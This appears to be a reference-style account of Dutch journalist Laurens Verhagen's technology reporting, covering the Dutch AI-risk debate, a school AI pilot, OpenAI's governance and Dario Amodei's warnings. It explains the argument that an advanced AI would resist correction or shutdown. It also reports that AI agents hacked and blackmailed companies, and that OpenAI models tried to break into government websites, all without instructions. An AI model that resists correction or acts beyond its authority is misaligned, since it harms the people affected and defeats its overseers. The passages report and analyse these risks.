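# Laurens Verhagen's reporting on AI for de Volkskrant

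## Verhagen's career and the Dutch debate he writes for

Laurens Verhagen (born 1969) is a Dutch journalist who covers technology for de Volkskrant, a national daily newspaper based in Amsterdam. In recent years he has written about generative AI, which is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and produces text, images or other material. His subjects also include chatbots such as ChatGPT and their use in schools, the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and attempts to repair the internet. He also reviews books, including Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus*.

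Since 2023, Dutch media have debated a question that bears directly on Verhagen's reporting. Some people warn that AI could end humanity, while others reply that such warnings mainly help the companies that build it.

### From web editor to technology reporter

Verhagen came to newspapers late, after working for news websites. The fullest account of his early career is an interview by Herwin Thole in Wijfjes and de Jong's *De hoofdredacteur* (2011), a collection of portraits of Dutch editors-in-chief. Verhagen studied philosophy at the University of Amsterdam and had no training as a journalist. At first he wanted to write about philosophy for a wider public, and he worked as an editor at *Filosofie Magazine* in 1998 and 1999. He then moved to Webwereld, a news site about information technology, where he rose to editor-in-chief. In 2006 he took the same post at NU.nl, a news site not tied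 to a newspaper or broadcaster.

By the time of the interview, NU.nl drew 5.5 million unique visitors a month with an editorial staff of thirteen. It ran short items, many from the news agency ANP. Verhagen supervised and wrote little, about one article and three commentaries a month besides a blog. NU.nl's income came entirely from advertising, and he held that the newsroom had to be completely separate from the sales department, because a site that weakens this separation stops taking its readers seriously. He turned down requests, passed on by sales staff, to write about advertisers' products. He was more relaxed about publishing quickly. If an editor knew a story was right but could not reach the people involved, he thought NU.nl should publish anyway and accept some errors, "as long as you are transparent" about where the news came from.

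Verhagen held those views fifteen years ago, when he ran a fast-moving news website that relied on agency copy, so they are poor evidence of how he handles a long newspaper article today. They do show that he had thought about commercial pressure on news well before he began covering AI companies.

In the same interview he also criticised newspaper publishers for having treated the internet as an afterthought for years, and he opposed a plan by the minister Ronald Plasterk to subsidise their digital projects. His one piece of advice to them was to specialise and stop copying NU.nl. Shortly afterwards, in February 2012, Huijzer reported in *Laurens Verhagen naar de Persgroep Digital* (2012) that Verhagen was moving to the online arm of De Persgroep, the Belgian newspaper publisher that owned de Volkskrant. De Persgroep presented him together with Mick Van Loon, who took charge of its popular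 news sites. By July 2013 Verhagen was online editor-in-chief of de Volkskrant. According to inct.nl's *Volkskrant wordt 100% deelbaar* (2013), he announced a new website built around sharing all the paper's content and said he could hardly wait for it.

It is less clear when he moved from that post to reporting. The index of his work on the website Journa begins in 2014. In June 2021 de Volkskrant published his *NPO wil onafhankelijk van big tech blijven* (2021), on the public broadcaster's wish to stay independent of the big technology companies, and in August 2022 he filled a page of the science section under the label "Technologie". He was therefore covering technology by the summer of 2022 at the latest, and probably at least a year earlier.

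### The newspaper and its readers

De Volkskrant began in 1919 as a Catholic paper, turned left in the 1960s and is now centre-left. Its owner, DPG Media (formerly De Persgroep), is the largest media company in the Netherlands. DPG's *The shift from print to digital* puts the paper's paid circulation at 322,473 and its daily online reach at 628,383. The Reuters Institute notes that DPG also owns NU.nl, so Verhagen's former and present employers now belong to the same group. When the Dutch competition authority let DPG buy the television company RTL Nederland, it required DPG to reinforce the editorial independence of its other news titles, including de Volkskrant.

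Verhagen's work also appears in Belgium through DPG Media, which owns de Volkskrant. DPG also owns De Morgen, a Dutch-language Belgian daily with a paid circulation of 63,538 and a daily online reach of 375,564. DPG Media's *Journalism in figures* mentions that its Belgian newsrooms republish articles from other DPG brands. Journa's *Laurens Verhagen*, the index page of his articles, lists De Morgen among his outlets, along with the popular Flemish news brand HLN and the magazine Humo. It is unclear how many of his articles are republished this way, and the copies may have different headlines and dates.

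### The argument about extinction

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The argument for taking it seriously is that if developers build a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, it will pursue whatever goals its training gave it. Those goals may differ from ours, since nobody can yet specify or check them precisely. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no way to be switched off, so the system would have reason to resist correction, even without malice. People would then be trying to stop something that plans better than they do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI tasked with making as many paperclips as possible, which works out that humans might turn it off and that their bodies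 contain atoms it could use for paperclips.

One can reject this argument by doubting that such a system is coming soon, that its goals will differ too much from ours, or that people will give it the means to act. Much of the Dutch debate, however, has been about who makes the argument and why.

On 30 May 2023 a group of technology executives and scientists signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Bill Gates and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Prize in computer science. That October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement with approval before an international summit on AI safety. A month later van Heezik's *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (2023), a long article in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, criticised the movement behind such warnings.

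Its main critic is Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology. Dobbe argues that talk of superintelligence conveniently helps technology companies keep regulation away by moving attention from present problems to possible future ones. Van Heezik cites a list of present problems from the American research institute DAIR, which includes exploited workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Van Heezik also notes that Sunak endorsed the warning and promised in the same speech not to rush into regulation. While Altman was discussing the dangers with politicians, OpenAI lobbied in Brussels to keep ChatGPT out of the "high risk" category of the EU's AI Act. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had set aside almost half a billion dollars to draw talented people into the field.

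This is decent evidence that a company can warn of catastrophe and fight rules at the same time, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true. Bengio said that today's systems were nowhere near an existential danger and that he could not be sure about the next few years, which doesn't sound like marketing. The article also overreaches on funding when it describes Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as a private body founded by technology billionaires, since Bostrom set it up within the University of Oxford. Van Heezik does concede that the billionaires' money is no proof of a conspiracy, and he describes the billionaires as competitors.

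Dobbe's second objection does address the argument itself. He doubts that anyone can build safety into an AI system through "alignment", the attempt to make it behave in line with human values. He says there is no safe atomic bomb, or even a safe hammer, because safety depends on use and context. This applies very well to people misusing AI, but less well to the paperclip case, where the AI, unlike a hammer, has a plan of its own.

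Joep Meindertsma, the Dutch entrepreneur who started Pause AI, a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful systems, takes the other side. He answers that people who worry about extinction also care about the nearer harms, and that the lack of scientific proof matters little when so much is at stake. He made some bold forecasts, including that an AI capable of ending humanity might exist within a year. His greatest worry, though, did not require superintelligence. He said an AI that finds security holes better than a good hacker could let anyone cripple most of the world's devices.

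A Dutch petition of June 2023 that called on politicians to take control of AI brought the two camps together. Meindertsma told van Heezik that his first draft gave extinction more prominence, but that he and the other initiators shifted the emphasis to bias, disinformation and privacy because fewer people would have signed otherwise. Well-known writers such as Bas Heijne signed it, but the digital rights groups Bits of Freedom and Waag Futurelab still refused. Two backers, Mark Thiessen and the former member of parliament Kees Verhoeven, argued for the petition in de Volkskrant on the day it went to the lower house.

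### The same dispute in 2026

By September 2026, AI companies were issuing more urgent warnings. Anthropic's chief executive called on AI developers to slow down deliberately, OpenAI asked the US Congress for safety measures, and a former Anthropic employee said that AI could destroy humanity within ten years. In NPO Radio 1's *Techexpert Bert Hubert over waarschuwing AI-topmannen*, Hubert, a regular Dutch commentator on technology, called the companies' warnings a kind of marketing strategy ahead of their stock market listings. He said they do this a few times a year, and each time they describe how dreadful their invention is, people want to hear more. He also found it incoherent to announce a terrible danger and then propose slowing down so little that hardly anyone would notice.

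Hubert accepted that AI could already do a lot of harm, but he held people responsible for it, because an AI cannot act outside the computer unless somebody connects it to the internet or to a laboratory. That summer AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked and blackmailed companies without specific instructions to do so. Hubert said that nobody should be surprised when a machine built for hacking hacks, and that governments ought to hold its makers to account. This is a good answer to people who treat AI as a force of nature, but a weaker answer to the extinction argument, because the companies did connect their agents. The marketing explanation also does not easily explain the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, who has no AI company to take public. The Nobel laureate's concerns about engineered viruses and cyberattacks came up in the same broadcast.

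The next discussion, NPO Radio 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI*, was about whether the public should distrust everything AI bosses present to it. Two of the guests have names similar to Laurens Verhagen's. Paul Verhagen, an analyst at the think tank HCSS, said the fundamental problem was the lack of democratic control over technology. He also pointed to the timing, with American elections close and Anthropic about to list its shares. Laurens Vreekamp, an AI expert, saw no need to distrust everything but thought company heads' predictions got disproportionate attention. Ilyaz Nasrullah, a digital strategist, wanted the companies to be legally liable and called their alarm a clever way to pass responsibility to governments, as social media firms had done. Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist, said Europe already had plenty of laws but doubted its will to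 enforce them.

Hardly anyone in these two broadcasts argued for leaving the companies unregulated. In 2023, Dobbe feared that talk of extinction would crowd out regulation. In 2026, the sceptics and the people they criticised both asked for rules, but disagreed about who should write them and who should pay when things go wrong.

Less sceptical coverage appeared within two weeks. On 26 September EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had tried to break into US government websites without instructions from their developers. The current affairs programme featured Laurens Dassen, leader of the political party Volt, who wanted the subject at the top of the political agenda. Other politicians had dismissed his concerns about AI in parliament the week before. EenVandaag wrote of systems that go their own way and no longer listen to their developers,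 the sort of human vocabulary Hubert had objected to on the radio. In October Nathalie Huigsloot asked Hubert and the computer scientist Felienne Hermans whether doom is realistic, in HP/De Tijd's *Met een AI-brein kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken* (2026).

Concern about the tone of the Dutch AI debate predates ChatGPT. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the cabinet, found that inflated expectations and exaggerated fears were distorting the discussion, and it called for more realism. Ontwerpen aan de Journalistiek's *Bepaalt journalistieke aandacht voor AI het denken in Nederland*, by a journalism research group, ties that finding to the growing volume of news coverage, a plausible but unproven link. The group cites foreign studies which found that reporters on new technologies often focus on the very hopeful and the very bleak, and that AI companies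 get ample room to promote their products. It adds that nobody had yet examined which narratives about AI Dutch journalists criticise and which they perpetuate.

### Which of his articles are open to read

Verhagen's articles might help fill that gap, but most are behind de Volkskrant's paywall. Journa lists 1,118 under his name up to the end of 2024, and for many of them only the headline and date are public.

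Verhagen's article *Het internet, maar sterk verbeterd* (20 August 2022) is free to read online because the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, which employs one of the two people he interviewed, has posted the newspaper pages. He discusses a new book by the media theorist Geert Lovink and one by the researcher Rudy van Belkom, and works through their proposals for a better web. He notes that promising to reclaim the internet is quite a claim, especially from an author who admits that critical books have had little effect so far. Lovink tells him that attempts to bring change through individual behaviour have failed. Van Belkom blames disinformation partly on human nature, since people look for news that confirms what they already believe. The article appeared three months before ChatGPT and concerns platforms and data, so it illustrates Verhagen's method more than his views on AI.

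Several of Verhagen's later pieces are public by title only. They include *Yuval Noah Harari orakelt in 'Nexus' over AI* (2024), a review; *Google geeft nu antwoorden met een chatbot* (2025), which offers four tips for readers; and *Anthropic-oprichter Dario Amodei bouwt aan AI en waarschuwt er tegelijk ook voor* (2026), whose title describes Amodei as building AI while warning against it. Because newspaper editors often write the headlines, these titles are evidence of what he covered and when, but not of what he argued.

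## Chatbots at school and at home

*Op deze vmbo-school mogen leerlingen AI gebruiken* ("At this vmbo school, pupils may use AI", 2 February 2026), by Verhagen and his colleague Irene de Zwaan, is about the Maarten van Rossem school in Arnhem. Vmbo is the pre-vocational track of Dutch secondary education, and many of the school's pupils are behind in their learning or in their command of Dutch. The full article is free to read online in scans of the newspaper pages.

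### What the pupils do with AI

The driving force is Wim van der Schouw, a 74-year-old former teacher who returned to the school after he retired. In a small room beside the assembly hall, his "AI cockpit", he helps colleagues make learning apps. Teachers build closed apps around their own subject material, and the lessons do not use ChatGPT. Van der Schouw considers the teachers' knowledge essential because they know where pupils get stuck.

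Drama teacher Roos Veenvliet noticed when she started in September that her pupils were full of ideas for plays, but some froze when they had to write dialogue. She is developing an app that turns their answers to questions about the characters and setting into a script, such as "The footballer in the spaceship". Veenvliet had feared that AI would undermine a subject that depends on creativity, but she now thinks the app turns pupils' ideas into something they can work with.

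A Dutch teacher uses the apps to simplify difficult exam texts. Her pupils practise step by step with parts of sentences and with signal words, which show how one sentence connects to the next, often in a familiar setting such as a vlog. In mathematics, pupils use an app to calculate areas. Their teacher likes that they can see the shapes and can also practise at home, where many of them can't count on their parents for help, especially if their first language isn't Dutch.

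The risk differs by subject. A pupil who practises areas with an app still has to calculate them alone in the exam, but the drama app does some of the writing that the pupil would otherwise have to learn. Verhagen and de Zwaan seem aware of this, because they put "own" in quotation marks when they describe pupils making their "own" scripts. Veenvliet reports that her pupils are visibly more confident and find it easier to begin. That has some value, but it is a teacher's impression of her own project, and a better test would be whether the same pupils later write better dialogue without the app.

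Van der Schouw also argues that closed apps reduce privacy risks and the chance of wrong answers. He is probably right about accuracy, since a teacher can test an app on material she knows well. Privacy is harder to judge because it depends largely on which company's AI model processes what the pupils type, and the two reporters don't name one.

### Nine pupils and a rise of three points

The school's management was cautious at first, but Van der Schouw won it over with a trial in mathematics. Nine final-year pupils who were doing badly in the subject worked through practice exams with AI support. Their average mark rose from 4.5 to 7.5 on the Dutch scale of 1 to 10, where 5.5 is the usual pass mark, and all nine passed.

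Several of the nine pupils must have improved a lot for the average to rise by three points. Even a pupil who went from a 1 to a 10 would have lifted it by only one point.

It is unclear whether AI caused the improvement. Verhagen and de Zwaan don't mention a comparison group of similar pupils who prepared for the exam without the apps. They also don't say how long the trial lasted, or whether the 4.5 and the 7.5 came from comparable tests. If the first figure was an average of school tests and the second came from the final exam, some of the difference may be due to the tests themselves.

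The most obvious alternative explanation for the rise is the help of the mathematics teacher, who gave the nine pupils extra explanation wherever they needed it. The reporters themselves write that the rise cannot be seen apart from this intensive guidance. Struggling pupils who get a teacher's close attention shortly before an exam would often improve with old exam papers too. The pupils might also have worked harder as the exam came closer.

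These nine took part because their marks were low, which could also account for some of the rise. Marks vary, so some of the nine had probably done worse than usual and would have moved back towards their normal level without any help, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. It probably can't produce a three-point rise by itself, but extra teaching and more practice could account for much of the rest.

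The apps may still have helped. AI can produce new practice questions at whatever level a pupil needs, which may leave the teacher more time to explain. In that case the combination of apps and teacher worked, and the fair comparison is with the same teacher spending the same number of hours on ordinary exam papers.

A randomised trial could make that comparison. Researchers would take a much larger number of struggling pupils, randomly give them either the apps or the old papers, and set everyone the same exam. Regression to the mean and last-minute effort would affect both groups about equally, so a clear difference in results would suggest that the apps caused it. Randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 have had conflicting results, so a success at one school may not recur at the next. A disappointing trial elsewhere wouldn't refute the Arnhem result, because a program that pupils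 use on their own is different from one that their teacher builds and supervises.

The school reports the result less cautiously than the newspaper does. Maarten van Rossem's *AI en ons onderwijs* (2026), the school's short account of the pilot, lists the rise from 4.5 to 7.5 as "demonstrable learning gain" and concludes that the approach leads to more equal opportunities. It refers to the article in de Volkskrant but leaves out that there were nine pupils and that experts had doubts. It mentions continuous guidance by teachers as a way to limit risks, but not as a possible cause of the higher marks.

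The same account recommends the pilot as a "scalable" example. The missing comparison matters here because another school can copy the app at little cost, but not the hours a mathematics teacher spends with nine weak pupils. If most of the gain came from those hours, a school that adopts only the software will see a much smaller gain.

### What the experts doubt

According to the introductory line under the printed headline, marks rose impressively "thanks to AI apps" but experts have serious doubts. None of the experts questions the marks in the article, though the line would lead a reader to expect it. They object to AI in education more generally, and most of their objections would stand even if the apps had caused the whole rise.

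Remco Pijpers specialises in digital literacy and ethics at Kennisnet, a foundation that works on technology in education. He thinks many schools moved too quickly to teaching pupils how to use chatbots, and he sees far too much emphasis on prompting, or writing instructions for a chatbot. One product that worries him is Microsoft's Reading Coach, which offers personalised exercises for pupils and dashboards for teachers. He fears that teachers will end up watching graphs on a screen instead of facing their pupils. He wants schools to consider more than measurable gains, including the habits pupils form and how their relationship with the teacher changes.

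This worry is reasonable for Reading Coach but applies less to Arnhem, where the teachers make the material themselves. In the mathematics trial there, pupils seem to have had more contact with their teacher. Anouk Derksen, the school's director, argues that the pilot gives teachers more control than most digital teaching materials do.

Siri Beerends, a cultural sociologist at the platform Setup and the University of Twente, goes further. She compares AI with social media, iPads and smartphones, which schools also greeted with enthusiasm before complications appeared. The reporters ask her about cases where AI helps with homework and marks do improve. Beerends answers that as a pupil she would feel neglected, and that young people may conclude they aren't worth human attention.

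She assumes that the app helps pupils learn and objects on other grounds, so better evidence about marks wouldn't settle the disagreement. Her objection also assumes that the app replaces a person. A pupil in Arnhem who has nobody at home to help with mathematics may have no help at all in the evening without the app.

Beerends also wants schools to demystify AI by showing pupils that it isn't intelligent and that people and scarce raw materials keep it running. She says pupils lose motivation when they believe AI does everything better. That is plausible, but her remedy is weaker, because the labour and materials behind a system don't determine what it can do. A pupil who has just watched a chatbot solve the homework will want to know why they should still learn to do it themselves. Beerends answers that better when she says schools should show what good and meaningful work looks like.

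Tom Naberink, who teaches at a university of applied sciences and develops AI tools for education, takes a position between the two camps. He says most pupils who use AI let it think for them and hardly check the results, which he calls cognitive laziness. But he sees great opportunities if schools invest in AI literacy, meaning a critical eye for the results and some knowledge of ethics, privacy and sustainability. He says schools now often leave this to one enthusiast. Things began in roughly the same way in Arnhem.

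Naberink makes the boldest claim in the article, that AI tutors are now about as reliable as the average subject teacher. He cites no study for it there, and even if it's true, pupils don't necessarily learn from correct explanations. He also has an interest in the claim, since he builds such tools and trains teachers and pupils. Shortly before Naberink appears, Pijpers complains that schools often depend on outside advisers and commercial suppliers for their AI policy. Verhagen and de Zwaan disclose Naberink's work but don't connect it with that complaint.

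### How the article is built

The article opens with the success of Veenvliet and her pupils, and the third paragraph gives the nine pupils' marks without any reservation. The reporters do not mention until the bottom of the first page that not everyone in education is convinced and that caution prevails. They then describe how the discussion on LinkedIn has polarised between teachers who regard AI as necessary preparation for the future and people who fear that pupils will lose their concentration and their ability to think for themselves. Pijpers and Naberink speak next. The article then returns to the school, moves on to Beerends, and ends with Veenvliet and a contented Van der Schouw, who sighs that he was born in the wrong era.

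Roughly two-fifths of the text goes to the school and about a third to its two critics, Pijpers and Beerends. This is fair for a report on a school, but the article also opens and closes with the school, and readers tend to remember those parts best.

A bigger weakness is where the caveat appears. The sentence about intensive guidance, which matters most for judging the marks, comes about two-thirds of the way through, long after the marks. Someone who reads only the first page will learn about the 7.5 but not about the extra teaching. The website's headline made this slightly worse. Judging by the article's web address, it credited AI with a sharp rise in mathematics marks "at this school", while the printed introduction referred to a group of final-year pupils. The reporters may not have written either line.

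The reporters quote no pupils in the article, although pupils appear in the photographs and Beerends and Veenvliet both make claims about how pupils feel. They also quote no researcher who measures the effects of teaching. Such a researcher would probably have asked about a comparison group straight away.

### Advice for users, and the first months of ChatGPT

Verhagen also writes for people who come across chatbots at home. On 27 June 2025, the newspaper's website published Verhagen's four tips on Google's chatbot answers in its "Beter leven" ("Better living") section. The tips are behind the paywall, but the section suggests that they offer practical help more than news about Google.

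In the Arnhem report, Verhagen and de Zwaan briefly point out that pupils increasingly meet AI even when they don't open a chatbot, for instance in Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. A school that bans ChatGPT therefore hasn't kept AI out of its pupils' homework. At the end of 2025 the Dutch education ministry published goals for digital literacy, which now include AI and which schools have to work into their teaching. The goals leave a lot of room for interpretation, so what pupils learn about AI still differs greatly from school to school.

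The article also includes some useful advice for adults from Pijpers. He observes that ChatGPT offers to help with a follow-up almost as soon as it has answered, and that accepting feels almost automatic. He says part of growing up is learning to keep some distance from such digital habits.

It is harder to establish what Verhagen thought of ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Journa's index of his work covers 2022 and 2023, but its overview gives dates without titles, so it doesn't show when he first wrote about the chatbot or what he thought it could do. *'ChatGPT is especially good at bluffing'*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine Cursor, reports how other people in the Netherlands saw ChatGPT at a March 2023 debate at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. People there generally felt that it still had much to learn. The writer Hannah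 van Binsbergen compared it to the invention of photography, which some artists rejected and others embraced.

Three years later, bluffing is a minor theme in the Arnhem report. Van der Schouw complains that the national debate still focuses too much on fraud and on hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Pijpers and Beerends hardly mention errors. They worry about what pupils will stop learning, and who will still give them attention, when chatbots' answers are good enough to rely on.

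## OpenAI, Anthropic and their leaders

Verhagen wrote about OpenAI's legal structure in May 2025, Dario Amodei in February 2026 and the attacks at Sam Altman's house in April 2026. Only the headlines, bylines and dates of these three articles are public.

### Who controls OpenAI

On 6 May 2025, De Morgen published Verhagen's *OpenAI wordt anders dan wat topman Sam Altman nodig achtte* (2025). The full headline translates roughly as "Contrary to what chief executive Sam Altman thought necessary, OpenAI will not become a commercial company after all". OpenAI had announced the day before that its nonprofit would keep control of its commercial arm.

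OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that meant to make its findings public and free to use. Developing large models required much more money, so in 2019, according to The Fletcher School, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under Altman's leadership, and Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in it. The subsidiary had a "capped-profit" structure, in which investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled both the nonprofit and the subsidiary, and had a duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. The board could dismiss the chief executive if it thought he was straying from that mission.

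OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and almost all the board's members have since been replaced. It is unclear whether Verhagen covered the episode.

Altman then tried to separate the company from the nonprofit. Hays (2024), in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, linked the plan to OpenAI's search for more investors. The commercial company would have given the nonprofit a large block of shares in exchange for its independence, leaving the nonprofit rich but no longer in charge of ChatGPT. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), a funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank required OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of 2025, and an earlier round gave it two years.

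OpenAI (2025) attributed its change of course to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The two attorneys general had power over OpenAI because they supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would stay in control and become a large shareholder. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests.

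The headline in De Morgen is accurate about control but could mislead readers about money. OpenAI had run a commercial arm since 2019, and the new plan made it more attractive to investors, since a public benefit corporation sets no limit on what they can earn. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. If he thought he needed to be able to raise such sums, he got most of what he needed, but he did not get freedom from the board.

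That may matter little in practice. A future board could fire the chief executive again, but Axios considered this extremely unlikely because Altman now had much tighter control of the board. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, complained that the plan kept the status quo, under which he said OpenAI had already rushed risky technologies to market. He added that Microsoft and Google had behaved far better, which is harder to establish. His main point is strong, though, because nonprofit control protects the mission only if board members are willing to overrule the chief executive, and most of those who tried in 2023 lost their seats.

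A specialist in nonprofit accountability, writing for The Fletcher School, points out that OpenAI has deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement and that few news outlets noticed. A board that wanted to stop a risky release would have to appeal to the mission, and the deletion weakens its case, though it doesn't by itself make any product more dangerous.

When OpenAI's restructuring ended on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held shares worth about $130 billion, according to the board's chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got a 27% stake, worth around $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

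De Volkskrant returned to OpenAI that winter, for ChatGPT's third anniversary. VU Amsterdam's *The Open AI party is over, for now* (2025) summarises the article without naming its writer, so it can't be credited to Verhagen. The AI researcher Frank van Harmelen told the newspaper that OpenAI has an aggressive commercial strategy while the consequences of its technology remain unclear, and that nobody would tolerate this from a pharmaceutical company. The comparison is useful because a drug maker has to satisfy an outside regulator before it sells anything, whereas OpenAI's long dispute over its structure was about which insiders should decide.

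### Amodei's warnings

On 24 February 2026, Verhagen published an article on Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that was already a public benefit corporation. Its headline was about building AI and warning about it at the same time.

Amodei had published his fullest warning four weeks earlier, on 26 January, in an essay of about 20,000 words called "The Adolescence of Technology", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes at length. He compares future AI systems running in a data centre to a "country of geniuses" that appears somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. He thinks a competent security official would describe such a country to a head of state as perhaps the most serious threat to national security ever. Amodei expects these systems so soon because AI has improved exponentially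 for a decade, but he concedes that this may not continue.

He then considers the risk that the AI could seize power itself, a milder form of the extinction argument in the Dutch debate. Semafor reports that Amodei considers disaster plausible, because AI is unpredictable, but not inevitable, and that he objects both to "doomerism" and to people who dismiss the risks.

He worries most about people misusing AI for biological attacks. Most individual attackers are disturbed people without much skill, and he fears that AI could let them kill on a scale that used to require expertise. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as this becomes possible, but he sees a serious risk of one with millions of casualties over several years and millions of users. He is right that even a tiny share of a very large number of users can be enough, but the size of the risk also depends on how much of the difficulty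 lies in knowledge, which a chatbot can supply, and how much in materials and laboratory skill.

In the essay, Amodei also warns about governments, especially autocratic ones. He singles out China, which he ranks second to the United States in AI and which already has an advanced surveillance state. He then turns to AI companies, including his own. They control the data centres and the expertise, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash through their products. He admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to write.

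In his best-known forecast, Amodei wrote that AI will "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Some coverage presented this as a prediction that the jobs will disappear. Kahn (2026) uses the word "eliminated" in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, and the Belgian site 21news made the same change. A disrupted job may still exist with different tasks, so the stronger claim needs separate evidence.

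Amodei also proposes remedies, including limits on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and laws that make AI companies more transparent. He suggests progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits, and tells billionaires that if they don't support a good tax they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also asks employers to use AI to do more with the same staff where they can. He admits that Anthropic would still have to sell to employers that use AI to cut costs instead, because the market will lead companies to cut costs anyway.

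### Whether the warning is marketing

Amodei's concern about safety is good for Anthropic's business. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* describes how it has helped the company win large corporate customers. Kahn explains that much of what Anthropic does to prevent catastrophes also makes its models more reliable and easier to control, which businesses will pay for. He therefore calls the essay a marketing message as much as a prophecy. He points out how often Amodei recommends Anthropic's "constitution", the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave, as protection against both bioterrorism and loss of control. The constitution also helps distinguish Claude from its competitors.

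Kahn is right not to accuse Amodei of insincerity. Someone who feared AI and someone who only wanted to sell it could both describe its dangers and present their own company as the careful one, so the essay's fit with Anthropic's brand is weak evidence about what Amodei believes.

The parts that don't help the company's image are better evidence. A company gains little by warning the public that firms like it might brainwash their users, or by proposing a special tax on its own future profits. The jobs forecast is more ambiguous, because an employer might hear it as a promise of lower wage costs. A tax proposal also costs the company nothing until a government acts on it, so a stronger test would be whether Anthropic supports a specific bill that would tax it.

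One version of the objection, from Bert Hubert, connects the companies' alarm with their coming stock market listings. But Amodei had been warning about bioweapons, job losses and AI that escapes control for years before that. A listing might explain why a company repeats such warnings more loudly, but not why Amodei began making them.

Others suspect Amodei of wanting influence more than customers. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words* (2025) reports that Amodei called this an outrageous lie. Huang has a commercial interest too, since the export controls Amodei wants would stop Nvidia from selling some chips to China.

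A more modest version of Huang's suspicion doesn't require Amodei to want a monopoly. Rules on transparency and safety cost least for companies that already do what the rules demand, and Anthropic would help to shape them as an adviser to governments. That is a reason for independent people to write the rules, and Amodei at least claims to agree. In a CBS interview reported in Rogelberg's *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (2025), he argued for more regulation and for leaving fewer decisions about AI to the heads of technology companies, himself included. On the day Verhagen's article appeared, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the concentration of power had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident".

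"By accident" is too kind to the companies, which raised the money and built the data centres on purpose, even if none of them planned the overall result. Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which partly answers the charge of greed. The pledge does less to reduce their power, because a founder who gives away $8 billion of $10 billion still has $2 billion and usually a say in where the rest goes.

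Verhagen asks in his headline why someone with these fears builds AI at all. An answer in Amodei's essay is that democracies have to stay ahead of autocracies while taking care to avoid a catastrophe. He also describes AI as such a "glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, that it will be very hard for civilisation to restrain. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better that careful companies in democratic countries are among the first to have it.

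The argument depends on the assumption that the race will continue "anyway". But a careful company that builds a better model gives its competitors a reason to hurry, and so helps make the race as unstoppable as its founder believes it is. Amodei's description of the prize applies to Anthropic as well, and he is hardly the best judge of whether the money has affected his reasoning.

Some Dutch observers do trust him. The writer Rutger Bregman told VU Amsterdam that Anthropic is significantly better than OpenAI and that its leader was prepared to risk his company for his principles. If he was, that is stronger evidence that he is sincere than any passage in the essay, because a marketing strategy isn't supposed to endanger the company.

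Amodei's record as a forecaster is more useful than his motives for judging whether the warnings are true, and it is mixed. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. By January 2026 this was largely true at Anthropic, but Kahn put the figure at most other businesses at 20% to 40%, up from almost nothing three years before. Amodei was roughly right about what AI could do but overestimated how fast other businesses would adopt it. Sceptical experts have underestimated the pace of progress. The day before ChatGPT came out, van Harmelen reportedly said that a natural conversation with AI on any subject might be ten years away, and he has since given up forecasting.

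### The attacks at Altman's house

On 15 April 2026, de Volkskrant published Verhagen's *Schietincidenten en molotovcocktails bij huis Sam Altman illustreren anti-AI-sentiment* ("Shooting incidents and Molotov cocktails at Sam Altman's house illustrate anti-AI sentiment").

On Friday 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2026), police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, about an hour later outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. He had a manifesto that warned of human extinction by AI. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson. That Sunday, someone fired a gun near the property, and police arrested two more people.

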